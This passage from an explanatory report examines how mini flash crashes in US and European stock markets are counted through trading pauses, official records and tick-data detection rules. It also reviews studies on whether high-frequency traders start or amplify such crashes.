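5. **Test for reversal.** Calculate the recovery ratio at the reopening and again 10 and 30 minutes later. The pause alone lasts at least five minutes, so a rule that requires recovery within two minutes would reject every event on the list.
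6. **Search for news.** Check company announcements, SEC filings, newswires and the halt lists themselves for a fixed period, for example from one hour before the move to one hour after. Record the sources searched, and keep a separate category for unclear cases.

The choice of starting price can change whether an event passes the recovery test. Suppose the $25.00 stock from the example drops to $23.75 in 40 seconds, pauses and reopens at $24.60. Measured from the reference price, the recovery ratio is (24.60 − 23.75) ÷ (25.00 − 23.75), or 68 percent. But the reference price is an average. If the last trade before the drop was at $25.20, the ratio is 0.85 ÷ 1.45, or 59 percent. The event passes a 50 percent test either way, but it passes a 60 percent test only in the first case. The last price before the drop is the better starting point because someone traded at that price.

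Checking more than 10,000 pauses for news by hand is a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with a random sample. Suppose 40 of 400 sampled pauses are flash crashes. The estimate for the year is then 10 percent of 10,763, or about 1,080, with a range of roughly 760 to 1,390 from sampling error. The sample should come from the whole year, because 400 consecutive pauses could all fall within two turbulent weeks.

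This filter counts only the flash crashes that were large and lasted long enough to cause a pause. The result should be labeled that way, because the total number of flash crashes is probably much higher.

### Why simple error bars are too narrow

The rise from 8,787 pauses to 10,763 is not in itself proof of a trend. The usual quick check treats each pause as an independent event, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The yearly totals would then have standard errors of about 94 and 104, and the difference between them a standard error of about 140. The actual rise of 1,976 is 14 times as large, but it looks conclusive only if the pauses are independent.

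The daily figures show that pauses are not independent. In 2025 there were an average of 43.1 pauses a day. If they were independent, the standard deviation would be the square root of 43.1, or 6.6, and only one day in ten would have more than about 52. The LULD Operating Committee reports a 90th percentile of 75.5. The median, 37, is also well below the average, as one would expect if a few very busy days accounted for much of the total. Shocks that hit the whole market push many stocks toward their bands on the same day, and one paused stock can make traders nervous about similar ones.

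The published numbers allow a rough correction. The 90th percentile is 32.4 above the average, which in a bell-shaped distribution would mean a standard deviation of about 25 a day, almost four times the Poisson figure. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 22. The difference between the yearly totals then has a standard error of about 530, and the rise is 3.7 times that. This is still strong evidence, but the calculation assumes that each day is independent of the day before.

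Turbulence tends to last longer than a day. In the extreme case where all five days of a week rise and fall together, each year has only about 50 independent observations. The standard error then grows to roughly 1,180, and the rise in pauses is only 1.7 times the standard error, less than the 2 analysts usually require. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and one where every day is independent. The rise may well reflect a lasting change in the market, but two yearly totals aren't enough to establish that.

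Daily counts from the halt lists allow a better test. An analyst can build thousands of simulated years by drawing whole weeks at random, with replacement, and see how much the yearly totals vary. The analyst can also remove the most turbulent month, such as April 2025, and check how much of the increase remains. Any count of flash crashes has the same problem, since many crashes also happen together.

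### What the other official records add

Several other records contain information about crashes or the failures behind them, but none is a direct count of flash crashes. Outsiders can see much more of some records than of others.

| Record | What is public | How often it appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LULD quarterly reports | Monthly statistics on limit states, pauses and reopenings | Due 30 days after each quarter | No individual events |
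| Clearly erroneous trade reports | Number of events per day | Quarterly | Bad trades inside the price bands |
| Regulation SCI notices | Almost nothing | As failures happen, with quarterly summaries of minor ones | Confidential, and limited to system failures |
| MIDAS data | Each security's daily trades, cancellations and volumes | Quarterly | Prices, and anything shorter than a day |
| Enforcement orders | A detailed account of one case | Irregularly, often years later | Events that broke no rule or that nobody pursued |

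The **LULD quarterly reports**, unlike the annual report, contain evidence on reversal. The plan requires them to show how far the price moved between the band and the reopening, with separate figures for pauses after falls and pauses after rises. They also give the highest, lowest and average prices in the five minutes after trading resumes. The reports must also show how many stocks paused more than once in a day, which helps with merging repeat pauses.

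The figures are averages and percentiles, but they can put limits on the number of reversals. Suppose a Tier 1 stock above $3 hits its lower band, 5 percent under the reference price. Its price has to rise 2.6 percent from the band to make up half of the fall. If the 90th percentile of price changes at reopening were 2 percent, fewer than one in ten of these pauses would have recovered halfway by then. For a Tier 2 stock with a 10 percent band, the price has to rise 5.6 percent. The average alone is much less useful, because it could be close to zero if half the stocks bounced back and the other half kept falling.

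A new quarterly report should appear about a month after each quarter ends, so the one covering the sell-off of November 5, 2026 should arrive around the end of January 2027. The public list may be out of date, however. In March 2026, the LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page listed reports from the last quarter of 2019 to the first quarter of 2025 and nothing newer. For the plan's early years, Moise and Flaherty (2017) compared how often limit states, pauses and clearly erroneous trades occurred before and after the plan took effect.

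**Clearly erroneous trade reports.** The number of canceled trades is no longer a good measure of how bad a crash was, though it seemed like one after the mass cancellations of May 6, 2010. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), which match those of the other US stock exchanges, largely eliminate reviews of trades during regular hours while price bands are in effect. A trade inside the bands stands, even if it was obviously a mistake.

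An exchange can still review a trade if the plan doesn't cover the security, if no bands were available, if the listing exchange had already halted the stock, or if a technical fault let the trade through outside the bands. It can also step in when the reference price was wrong, for example after a stock split or when a stock resumed trading without an auction following a pause. To do so, an officer of the exchange has to decide that the reference price was clearly out of line with the stock's value. This is one of the few human decisions likely to appear in these records.

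No clearly erroneous events occurred in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to the LULD Plan. There were about 35 pauses on an average day that year, so the absence of canceled trades doesn't mean that markets were calm. The reports now mostly measure how often the bands failed or were missing. A long series of these counts can't show a trend in crashes unless the analyst allows for changes in the rules. The quarterly figures also cover only the hours when bands are in effect, which leaves out mistakes made in the early morning or evening, when fewer people are trading.

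Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (SCI) applies to exchanges, large alternative trading systems, clearing agencies and the processors that combine market data. These organizations must notify the SEC immediately when responsible staff have reason to believe there has been a significant disruption, intrusion or compliance failure, and must send a written notice within 24 hours. They report minor disruptions and intrusions in a quarterly summary. Late reports of SPY trades on the public feed, like those on May 6, 2010, would probably lead to a notice today.

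The SEC treats these notices as confidential, so an outsider can't count them. Exchanges also post outage notices on their websites, and an analyst can save those and match them to price data. The posted notices will be incomplete, and many outages never move a price. The bigger limitation is that the regulation doesn't cover ordinary trading firms. A faulty program at such a firm could cause a crash while every exchange system worked properly, and no one would have to file a notice.

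The public MIDAS files don't include prices, so an analyst has to find crashes by other means. The files can then show whether the affected stocks usually have more cancellations per trade than similar stocks that didn't crash. They show much less about what happened during the crash, because the figures cover whole days. If a stock normally has 40,000 cancellations a day, a burst of 2,000 in two seconds raises the daily total by only 5 percent, which could easily be normal variation.

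**Enforcement orders.** The SEC publishes its orders and court complaints, which often describe who noticed a problem, what they tried, and how long it took. The other records leave these details out, so the orders and complaints are the best public source on human decisions inside trading firms. However, they appear long after the events. The SEC's order against the trading firm Knight Capital came in October 2013, more than 14 months after the firm's faulty program ran, and the charges against Sarao came nearly five years after the May 2010 flash crash.

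The number of orders in a year depends on how many cases the SEC chooses to bring, so a rise may reflect new priorities or more staff. Failures that someone stops quickly seldom lead to a case, so these orders would make the success rate for stopping failures look much too low. The account in an order may also come from a settlement, in which the firm often neither admits nor denies the findings. A dataset should record both the date of the event and the date the order was published, because using only the publication date would put many crashes in the wrong year.

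The SEC can see much more. Under the SEC-approved plan, it can ask the listing exchanges for every order that traders entered during pauses and limit states, which the exchanges send with a request for confidential treatment. After a significant market event, it can also require the operating committee to publish an analysis within 30 days or by a later agreed date. The committee has to write these reports only if the SEC asks, but they are worth looking for after any day with an unusual number of pauses.

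## Counting with trade and quote records

A count of trading pauses probably leaves out most mini flash crashes. To find them, researchers search trade and quote data, the time-stamped record of every reported trade and best quote, using a rule that flags unusual price moves. The count depends heavily on the rule. In a preliminary draft of *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) applied two common rules to the same 74 US stocks. One flagged 510 events and the other about 29,400.

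Suppose a stock falls 1 percent, from $50.00 to $49.50, in one second over 12 trades, each at a lower price than the one before. If the stock is in Tier 1 and its reference price is $50.00, its lower band is at $47.50. The price stays $2.00 above the level where a limit state could begin, so the fall will not appear in the pause count.

### The Nanex rule

Nanex, the market data company that disputed the official account of May 6, 2010, introduced the name "mini flash crash" in a blog post that year, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*. Most later counts use its rule. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, state it as three conditions for a fall:

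1. The price ticks down at least 10 times before it ticks up.
2. The price changes happen within 1.5 seconds.
3. The total fall is more than 0.8 percent.

The same conditions apply to a rise, with the direction reversed. The $50.00 stock meets the conditions for a fall because its 12 trades, each at a lower price than the last, make 11 downward ticks in one second, and the price falls 1 percent.

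*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) words the rule slightly differently, requiring a one-way move of more than 0.8 percent over more than ten trades in less than 1.5 seconds. Counting trades instead of ticks can change the result. If three of the 12 trades had repeated the previous price, there would have been only eight downward ticks, and the event would have failed Golub's rule. It could still have passed the 2025 rule if the analyst treated a repeated price as part of a one-way move.

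The rule is good at finding fast, unbroken runs in busy stocks, but it misses some much larger moves. A fall from $50 to $45 in three trades doesn't count because it has too few ticks. A single trade at a slightly higher price can split a long fall into two runs that are both too short. U.S. Silica's 9 percent drop in 2013 took less than two seconds. If it took 1.8 seconds, Henrichs and colleagues would exclude it as too slow, yet they would count the 1 percent fall in the example.

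The Nanex rule doesn't check for news or require the price to recover, and many of the moves it flags don't quickly reverse. A Nanex count is therefore a count of possible flash crashes, though most of the literature calls every one of them a crash.

### Extreme price movements

Brogaard and colleagues (2018), as described in a draft by Desagre and colleagues, divided the trading day into ten-second intervals and calculated each stock's return in every interval. They counted the largest 0.1 percent of each stock's returns, up or down, as extreme price movements, and found 45,200 of them in 40 large US stocks over 2008 and 2009.

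That number depends mostly on the definition. A regular trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so a rule that flags one in a thousand will flag about 2.3 per stock per day, whether the year is calm or in crisis. When Desagre and colleagues used 1.5-second intervals, the rule flagged 29,424 of 29,390,400, again about one in a thousand. An analyst who recalculates the cutoff every year can't find a trend, because the count barely changes. To find one, the analyst has to set the cutoff using a base period, such as the first year of data, and then keep it fixed.

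The method works for stocks that trade too seldom to produce ten ticks in a second, and it compares each stock with its own usual behavior. But many of the moves it flags are small. The median move was 0.44 percent in the ten-second study and 0.40 percent in the 1.5-second comparison, where the median for events that met the Nanex rule was 1.12 percent.

Fixed intervals also hide some crashes. If the $50.00 stock drops to $49.50 and recovers to $50.00 within one ten-second interval, the return for that interval is zero and the crash isn't counted. If the drop straddles two intervals, it may show up as two falls of half a percent. Desagre and colleagues tried measuring from the highest to the lowest price within each interval, which catches drops that reverse within an interval but can still split a drop that straddles two.

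### The drift-burst test

Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, look for a price that moves too steadily in one direction for ordinary volatility to explain. Their starting point is a standard model in which a change in the logarithm of the price has three parts:

**price change = drift × time + volatility × random shock + jumps**

A drift burst is a short period when the trend in a price, called drift, becomes so steep that it dominates the random shocks. Over a few minutes, the trend is normally too small to see among the shocks. This is because drift moves the price over a short time *h* by an amount proportional to *h*, while shocks move it by an amount proportional to √*h*. If the interval becomes 100 times shorter, the effect of drift shrinks 100-fold but the effect of the shocks shrinks only 10-fold.

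The test compares the two effects. Leaving out a constant and the corrections for noise, the statistic is:

**T = (estimated drift × h) ÷ (estimated volatility × √h) = √h × estimated drift ÷ estimated volatility**

If a contract normally moves about 0.1 percent in five minutes and it falls 0.5 percent, T is roughly −5. Without a drift burst, T approximately follows a standard bell curve. The usual cutoff of 2 would be too low because Christensen and colleagues calculate T every five seconds, up to about 10,000 times a day, and hundreds of readings would pass it by chance.

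They estimate drift over five minutes and volatility over 25, weighting recent prices more heavily. They use the midpoint between the best bid and best offer instead of trade prices, and count at most one burst in any five-minute window. Their data cover only the busier hours of the day for six heavily traded futures contracts, from January 2012 to December 2017, with the E-mini starting in January 2010.

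The count depends heavily on the cutoff, even among events that are very unlikely to be chance. In the E-mini there were 549 bursts with T above 4.0 in either direction, 202 above 4.5, 78 above 5.0 and 11 above 6.0. Over 2,053 trading days, the rate ranges from one burst every four days to one every 187. Christensen and colleagues expected practically no false positives at any of these levels, so the analyst can't choose a cutoff on statistical grounds alone and has to decide how extreme a move must be to count as a crash.

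This test suits crashes that build over minutes, and it clearly flags the one on May 6, 2010. The one-second fall from $50.00 to $49.50 would probably look like a jump, which counts as normal in the model. The test can also miss mild bursts. In one set of simulations at the 99 percent level, it caught 97 percent of the steepest bursts but only 40 percent of the mildest, and that 40 percent fell to 8 percent when volatility surged at the same time.

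Not all drift bursts reverse. At the 4.5 cutoff, about 29 percent did not reverse in the next five minutes. A drift burst can also have an obvious cause. On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and stock futures plunged and recovered. Christensen and colleagues include this example, but it fails the news test for a flash crash because an outside event explains the move, even though the report was false.

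The calculation is easy to repeat. Sjoerup's *DriftBurstHypothesis* is a free package for the programming language R that computes the statistic.

### The state-space method

Tee and Ting (2019), in *Cross-Section of Mini Flash Crashes and Their Detection by a State-Space Approach*, define a mini flash crash as a significant deviation from a normal price process. A state-space model treats the price people see as an imperfect reading of a value they can't see. The simplest version has two equations:

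**hidden value now = hidden value a moment ago + new information**

**traded price = hidden value + short-lived noise**

After each trade, a program updates its estimate of the hidden value, forecasts the next price and calculates the normal size of a forecast error. It flags a trade when the error is too large. If errors for the $50.00 stock are usually about 0.05 percent, a sudden 1 percent drop is 20 times the normal error, so the program flags it whether the drop took 12 trades or two.

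Tee and Ting report that their method captures a much broader range of events than existing methods. They find that mini flash crashes spike around major information events, and they interpret this as the market absorbing news faster. Many of these events would therefore fail the news test, and an analyst counting flash crashes would have to remove them.

Different rules also give different answers about which stocks are most at risk. Tee and Ting find that large, liquid stocks are consistently more robust. Desagre and colleagues apply the Nanex rule to 40 large, 40 medium and 40 small companies, and find that 83 percent of events hit the large ones and 2 percent the small ones. Much of that difference probably comes from the rule's requirement for ten ticks in 1.5 seconds, which a thinly traded stock can rarely meet however far its price falls.

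### Published counts

The most cited count, from Johnson, Zhao and colleagues' *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), is 18,520 crashes and spikes in US stocks between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* gives their counting rule, which matches Golub's version of Nanex's rule. The treasury crash study put the US figure at about a dozen a day in 2017. Traders had given CNN Money the same round number four years earlier, so the 2017 figure may not be a new count.

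The events are very unevenly spread over time. Golub and colleagues studied September to November 2008 and May 2010 because those months had the most crashes. The four months contained 5,140 events, 28 percent of the five-year total, and October 2008 alone had 2,919. The five-year average of 14 a day is therefore too low for the financial crisis and too high for the quiet years around it.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, counted 5,529 events in 478 stocks from the S&P 500 during 2007 and 2008. Their time stamps were accurate only to one second, so they spread trades evenly within each second and extended the time limit for an event from 1.5 seconds to two. Morgan Stanley's stock accounted for 717 of the events.

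Desagre and colleagues report that Félez-Viñas counted 2,105 events in Spain's IBEX 35 index and 947 in Italy's FTSE MIB from November 2012 to April 2013. The draft gives daily rates of 17 events for Italy and 8 for Spain, but these fit the totals only if the country labels are swapped. Desagre and colleagues also report that the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found only 40 events in FTSE 350 stocks from January 2014 to June 2015.

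The FCA's rule was much stricter than the others. The move had to be at least 1 percent and more than three times the stock's average variation over the previous 20 trading days. Trading volume had to be in its top 5 percent, and at least half of the move had to reverse within 30 minutes. Desagre and colleagues do not count these events as mini flash crashes because the move could last up to ten minutes. But the rule is the only one here that requires a reversal, so it comes closest to the definition of a flash crash.

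| Count | Sample | Events | Stock-days per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | US stocks, January 2006 to February 2011 | 18,520 | About 550 |
| Golub and colleagues | US stocks, four volatile months | 5,140 | About 130 |
| Braun and colleagues | 478 large US stocks, 2007 and 2008 | 5,529 | 44 |
| Desagre and colleagues (draft) | 120 US stocks, 2008, 2009 and one week of 2010 | 510 | 120 |
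| Félez-Viñas, Spain | 35 stocks, six months | 2,105 | 2 |
| Félez-Viñas, Italy | 40 stocks, six months | 947 | 5 |
| FCA | 350 UK stocks, 18 months | 40 | About 3,300 |
| Henrichs and colleagues, 2014 | 100 liquid US stocks | 526 | 48 |
| Henrichs and colleagues, 2021 | 100 liquid US stocks | 1,461 | 17 |

The last column is calculated from the number of stocks and trading days, assuming 8,000 securities for the first two rows. The rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, far too much to reflect real differences between markets. If the differences were real, Spanish stocks in 2013 would have crashed about 20 times as often as large US stocks did during the financial crisis. Differences in detection rules and data probably explain most of the variation.

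Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, developed a new detection method in response to such problems. They conclude that the choice of method is critical and urge regulators not to draw hasty conclusions from any single method.

### Did crashes become more common between 2014 and 2021?

Henrichs and colleagues provide the most useful comparison over time because they applied the same rule to two separate years of US data. They chose 100 liquid stocks for each year and searched the whole day, including trading before the open and after the close. The count rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021, 2.8 times as many.

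Much of the increase came on January 28, 2021, when there were 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines. Henrichs and colleagues attribute that week's surge to a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces traders who had bet against a stock to buy it back, pushing the price up further. Without that day, the 2021 total falls to 969, and the rise to 1.8 times.

Removing the busiest day from only one of the years isn't quite fair, though, since the busiest day of 2014 had 33 events. The table shows how the comparison changes under several choices.

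| Choice | 2014 | 2021 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events, 1.5-second limit | 526 | 1,461 | 2.8 |
| All events, 2-second limit | 585 | 1,564 | 2.7 |
| Falls only | 282 | 811 | 2.9 |
| Without American Airlines on January 28 | 526 | 1,017 | 1.9 |
| Without January 28, 2021 | 526 | 969 | 1.8 |
| Without the busiest day of each year | 493 | 969 | 2.0 |

The ratio depends heavily on one stock on one day, and hardly at all on the time limit or the direction of the move. Every version shows a substantial rise, but as with the pause totals, two years of clustered events can't establish a trend, and there are other reasons for caution.

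Only 81 of the stocks appear in both lists. Tesla, Nvidia and Moderna are only in the 2021 list, and Sears and SunEdison are only in the 2014 list. This change in stocks could have raised or lowered the count, and repeating the comparison on the 81 shared stocks would show which. The rule may also have become easier to meet. If traders split the same order into more, smaller trades, more price moves will reach ten ticks within 1.5 seconds, even if prices move no further.

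Christensen and colleagues also found some evidence of an increase in six futures contracts, where the number of drift bursts grew by 5 to 10 percent a year, although the trend was not statistically significant for every contract. At those rates, the count would be 1.4 to 1.9 times as high after seven years, which is close to the stock figures without January 28. The agreement is only suggestive because the markets, years and types of event differ.

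None of these counts uses data from after 2021, so they can't show whether mini flash crashes have become more or less common in the five years since.

### How to make a new count

An analyst with trade and quote data can avoid most of these problems by making the important choices before seeing any results.

1. Write down the rule in advance. It should give the minimum size, the maximum duration, the number of ticks and the treatment of repeated prices. It should also say whether the ticks must all come from one exchange or can come from the combined record of all of them. If the size cutoff is a percentile, take it from a base period and keep it fixed.

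2. Use one list of stocks for every year, and include the stocks that had no events. In the dataset used by Desagre and colleagues, 74 of the 120 stocks had at least one event. The rate is one event per 120 stock-days with all of them and one per 74 without the others, which makes crashes look much more common than they were. A list of survivors has a different flaw. Braun and colleagues kept only stocks that traded throughout 2007 and 2008, which leaves out Lehman Brothers, the bank that failed in September 2008. If companies disappear during the period, report one result for the shared list and another for a list renewed each year.

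3. Separate regular hours from early and late trading. In both years that Henrichs and colleagues studied, events were most common just after the 9:30 a.m. opening and after the 4:00 p.m. close. Only events in regular hours are comparable with trading pauses. The first and last five minutes of the regular day also deserve their own line, since they held 27 percent of the events in the draft by Desagre and colleagues but make up less than 3 percent of trading time.

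4. Clean the data. Remove canceled and corrected trades, opening and closing auctions, and trades that reached the public feed late. In the example of the $50.00 stock, one late report of a trade at $50.00 in the middle of the fall would look like an upward tick. It would break the run of 11 downward ticks in two, and the crash would vanish from the count.

5. Set a rule for merging events. Braun and colleagues found that 9 percent of the seconds with an event had more than one. In the busiest second, at 10:35:01 on December 10, 2008, they counted eight events, but these involved only six energy companies, because Valero counted once on each of three exchanges. The merging rule also limits the damage from extreme days. With a 30-minute rule like the one for pauses, a 16-hour trading day has room for only about 32 episodes, against the 444 events in American Airlines on January 28, 2021.

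6. Check for reversal and news, as with trading pauses. Report how many events pass each check, so that readers can see the number of candidates and the number of flash crashes.

7. Publish a sensitivity table like the one for 2014 and 2021. It should vary the size, duration and merging rules, and show the count with and without the busiest day and the busiest stock.

Changing the time window used to identify crashes can change a study's conclusion as well as its count. Liu (2023), in *Does speed bump resolve the problems of mini flash crashes?*, used 2017 data to study an exchange that had begun delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay appeared to make mini flash crashes less likely when Liu used windows of 1.5 and 15 seconds, but more likely with windows of 90 and 180 seconds.

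## Deciding whether automated trading was responsible

The counts in the previous section are based on prices, so they show that a stock fell 1 percent in a second, but not who sold it or why. People still often read them as counts of crashes caused by algorithms. Henrichs and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms handled 92 percent of US stock volume in 2019. At that level, algorithms would be present in almost every crash even if they had caused none.

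### Three claims that need different evidence

"Automated trading caused the crash" can mean that a program started the price move, that programs made it worse, or that programs withdrew the bids that would have stopped it. One event can involve all three, as on May 6, 2010, when a fund's program was selling before the plunge, high-frequency traders sold on the way down, and market makers' systems paused.

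| Claim | What would establish it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A program started the move | The first orders that moved the price, the account behind them, and a log showing that a program chose them | Heavy automated trading during the crash |
| Programs amplified the move | Programs' net selling during the fall, and evidence that the price would have fallen less without it | The fact that programs sold |
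| Programs withdrew liquidity | A record of every order, showing that programs canceled bids, or stopped replacing them, before the price fell through that level | An empty order book afterwards, since sellers may have used up the bids |

Whether high-frequency traders amplified the crash also depends on the comparison. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did nothing unusual for them on May 6, but they probably still pushed the price lower than it would have gone if they had stopped selling at 2:41. An analyst who uses the word "amplified" therefore has to say which comparison it refers to.

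Most of the research is about high-frequency traders, who are only one kind of automated trader. A study that sorts traders by speed would classify the mutual fund whose program was selling on May 6 as slow. A finding that slow traders started a crash therefore doesn't show that it was started by people rather than programs.

### Orders that sweep through one exchange

Golub and colleagues looked for causes in the orders themselves, concentrating on the intermarket sweep order. This type of order exists because of a US order protection rule, which generally stops an exchange from trading at a price worse than the best quote on another exchange. The rule protects only the best quote on each exchange. A trader who sends a sweep order takes over the duty of respecting those quotes, so the exchange that receives it can trade at once without checking prices elsewhere.

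Suppose exchange A has bids for 300 shares at $20.00, 200 at $19.90 and 500 at $19.60, while exchange B has bids for 300 at $20.00 and 5,000 at $19.99. A trader sends B an order to sell 300 shares, which covers B's protected quote, and at the same moment sends A an order to sell 1,000. The order at A trades down to $19.60, a fall of 2 percent, although B still has buyers for 5,000 shares at $19.99.

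Goldman Sachs shares fell this way on October 7, 2008, dropping $1.89, or 1.6 percent, in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovering. The fall consisted of 58 trades totaling 86,000 shares on the New York Stock Exchange, and all but the first trade carried the sweep mark.

Golub and colleagues classified 3,488 of their 5,140 mini flash crashes, or 68 percent, as the result of sweep orders. Another 238, about 5 percent, began with ordinary orders that an exchange had partly routed elsewhere before filling the rest itself at worse prices. They could not classify the remaining 1,414.

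This is good evidence about how the price fell but weak evidence about who was responsible, because the data did not identify any traders. Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders because the crashes were so fast and because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders themselves, but they presented this as speculation. A broker can also send a sweep order for a pension fund, and that trade carries the same mark as a high-frequency trader's.

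They also blamed the way US trading is split among many exchanges. Félez-Viñas, whose counts for Spain and Italy appear in the previous section, found instead that splitting trading across venues reduced the number of mini flash crashes, according to the December 2019 draft by Desagre and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because European markets have no equivalent of the US order-protection rule, which lets an order ignore most of the bids on other exchanges. Having several exchanges could help in general but do harm when combined with that rule.

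Golub and colleagues also found signs of withdrawn liquidity. In 1,953 of the crashes, or 38 percent, no one traded against the best quotes on the public feed, which suggests that traders had canceled those quotes before the feed could show the cancellations. The data don't show who canceled them, or whether they did so before the first sale or in response to it. A regression linked these disappearing quotes to faster and smaller crashes, but its reported precision was 54.8 percent. If that figure is the share of crashes it classified correctly, always guessing that the quotes had not disappeared would have been more accurate, at 62 percent.

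### One large order or many small ones

Johnson and colleagues proposed that mini flash crashes come from many programs reacting to one another. Braun and colleagues tested this on their 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that a chain reaction among programs would lower the best bid in many small steps, while one large market order would lower it in a single jump. So for each event, they measured the largest single jump in the best bid if the price fell, or in the best offer if it rose.

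The largest jump was at least 0.5 percent in 57 percent of the falls and 60 percent of the rises. The paper's abstract attributes "at least 60 percent" of events to large market orders, but the two figures average about 59 percent. In 40 percent of the falls and 45 percent of the rises, a single order moved the quote enough to meet the 0.8 percent size test.

These figures count against the idea that most mini flash crashes are chain reactions, but they don't show that people caused the crashes. Braun and colleagues claimed only that any trader, human or automated, could have sent such an order. They also conceded that their one-second time stamps limited the test.

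Braun and colleagues judged how large an order was by how far it moved the quote, so an order for 300 shares could count as large if few bids were waiting. They saw the effect of thin order books in two stocks. Goldman Sachs, whose book had many empty price levels, had 124 events in 2008, compared with nine for Apple, whose book was densely filled.

Henrichs and colleagues repeated the test for 2014 and 2021, adding up the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved 0.8 percent. The biggest price jumps tended to occur with the smallest volumes, the opposite of what one would expect if unusually big orders were the main cause. The gap between the best bid and best offer also began to widen before the events. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that a brief shortage of waiting orders probably caused many of the events. The shortage began with cancellations and turned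 into a crash when a market order arrived.

That shifts the focus from who sold to who stopped offering to buy. But Henrichs and colleagues had only trades and best quotes, so they had to infer the cancellations deeper in the order book. They argue that the type of trader doesn't matter, because anyone can cancel an order. That may be right for preventing crashes, but it's hard to decide whether automated trading was responsible when the data don't identify the traders.

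### What high-frequency traders did

A few datasets do label the traders. The most widely used comes from Nasdaq, which identified 26 high-frequency firms and gave each of its trades a two-letter code. One letter shows whether one of the 26 demanded liquidity, by sending an order that traded immediately, and the other shows whether one of them supplied it, by leaving an order waiting.

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) used this dataset to study the 45,200 ten-second price moves described in the previous section. On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during these moves, absorbing the imbalance created by other traders. This held only when one stock moved alone, and when several stocks made extreme moves at the same time, they demanded more liquidity than they supplied. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence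 that high-frequency traders caused the moves.

A related result in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) bears on the withdrawal claim. Sokolov notes that when a price falls fast, liquidity providers have a reason to stay, since they can buy cheaply before a rebound, and a reason to leave, since the price may keep falling. He found that the reason to stay was stronger in Canadian and US data. Sokolov was one of the researchers on the Brogaard study, so this is not an independent check. An average over many price moves could also hide a few in which nearly everyone left.

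Desagre and colleagues used the same Nasdaq labels to study 510 mini flash crashes in 74 stocks. To measure amplification, they calculated each group's net imbalance:

**net imbalance = trades in the direction of the crash − trades against it**

A group's net imbalance counts both the liquidity it demands, through orders that trade immediately, and the liquidity it supplies, through orders already waiting in the market. Suppose that during a fall, high-frequency traders' immediate orders sell 900 shares and buy 300, while their waiting orders buy 500 and sell 100. The immediate orders add 600 shares of net selling and the waiting orders offset 400, which leaves a net imbalance of 200 shares in the direction of the crash. An analyst who looked only at the waiting orders would conclude that these traders had cushioned the fall.

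A July 2019 draft by Desagre and colleagues described the behavior of high-frequency traders as mostly "virtuous", but the December draft called it ambiguous. By the imbalance measure, high-frequency traders made extreme 1.5-second price moves worse, and slower traders helped prices recover. In a regression that controlled for other factors, high-frequency traders on average reduced their demand for liquidity during these moves. That average combined a reduction in large stocks with an increase in small ones, where they may have done the most harm.

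The same draft reports that high-frequency traders' participation in the preceding interval was by far the main predictor of a mini flash crash. One would expect this timing whether they started the crashes or were the first to react to something else.

Another comparison in the draft seems to overstate how much high-frequency traders' participation rose during mini flash crashes. They took part in 62 percent of Nasdaq trades during the crashes, compared with 18 percent in the average 1.5-second interval. But the median interval had no Nasdaq trades, and the averages appear to count such intervals as zero participation. If so, leaving them out would at least double the normal figure, to 36 percent or more.

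In a 2025 study, Desagre and colleagues defined crashes by sequences of price ticks, which gave each crash an exact start and end. They found no evidence that high-frequency traders triggered the crashes, but found that the traders made them worse by adding to the net imbalance in the direction of the move.

The clearest case against high-frequency traders comes from France. In *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) examined 148 flash crashes in 37 large stocks on the Paris exchange in 2013. The French market regulator had classified traders as high-frequency firms, investment banks with high-frequency trading, or everyone else. Bellia and colleagues concluded that most of the crashes began with fast trading by investment banks and their clients. Market makers then made the falls worse, especially when several stocks fell together. Those at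 the banks began to sell, while those at the high-frequency firms contributed mainly through their quotes. Slow traders supplied the liquidity.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Events | Did high-frequency traders start them? | Did they make them worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brogaard and colleagues | 45,200 ten-second moves in 40 large US stocks | Little evidence | Not when one stock moved alone; they took liquidity when several moved |
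| Desagre and colleagues, December 2019 draft | 510 mini flash crashes and about 29,400 extreme moves in 74 US stocks | Their activity predicted mini flash crashes | Depends on the measure and the size of the company |
| Desagre and colleagues, 2025 | Events defined by tick sequences | No evidence | Yes |
| Bellia and colleagues | 148 flash crashes in 37 French stocks | Yes, mostly banks and their clients | Yes |

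Part of the disagreement comes from how the datasets label firms. The 26 firms Nasdaq labels as high-frequency traders do not include large firms that combine high-frequency trading with other business, because Nasdaq could not separate the two. In the French data, investment banks with high-frequency trading made 61 percent of all trades, compared with 21 percent for the specialist firms. If US banks behaved like the banks in the French market, the Nasdaq data would count their trades as those of slow traders. Brogaard and colleagues could then be right that the specialist firms didn't start the moves, and Bellia and colleagues could also be right that high-frequency traders did.

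The studies also examine different events. On June 25, 2013, shares of the French company Technip fell 2.35 percent in about 15 minutes and then partly recovered. Bellia and colleagues count this as a flash crash because the price kept moving in one direction. The day's largest ten-second fall, of 0.25 percent, came more than an hour earlier, when the price was fluctuating without a trend. Brogaard and colleagues' method would flag the earlier period and miss the crash. A trader could easily supply liquidity in one episode and demand it in the other.

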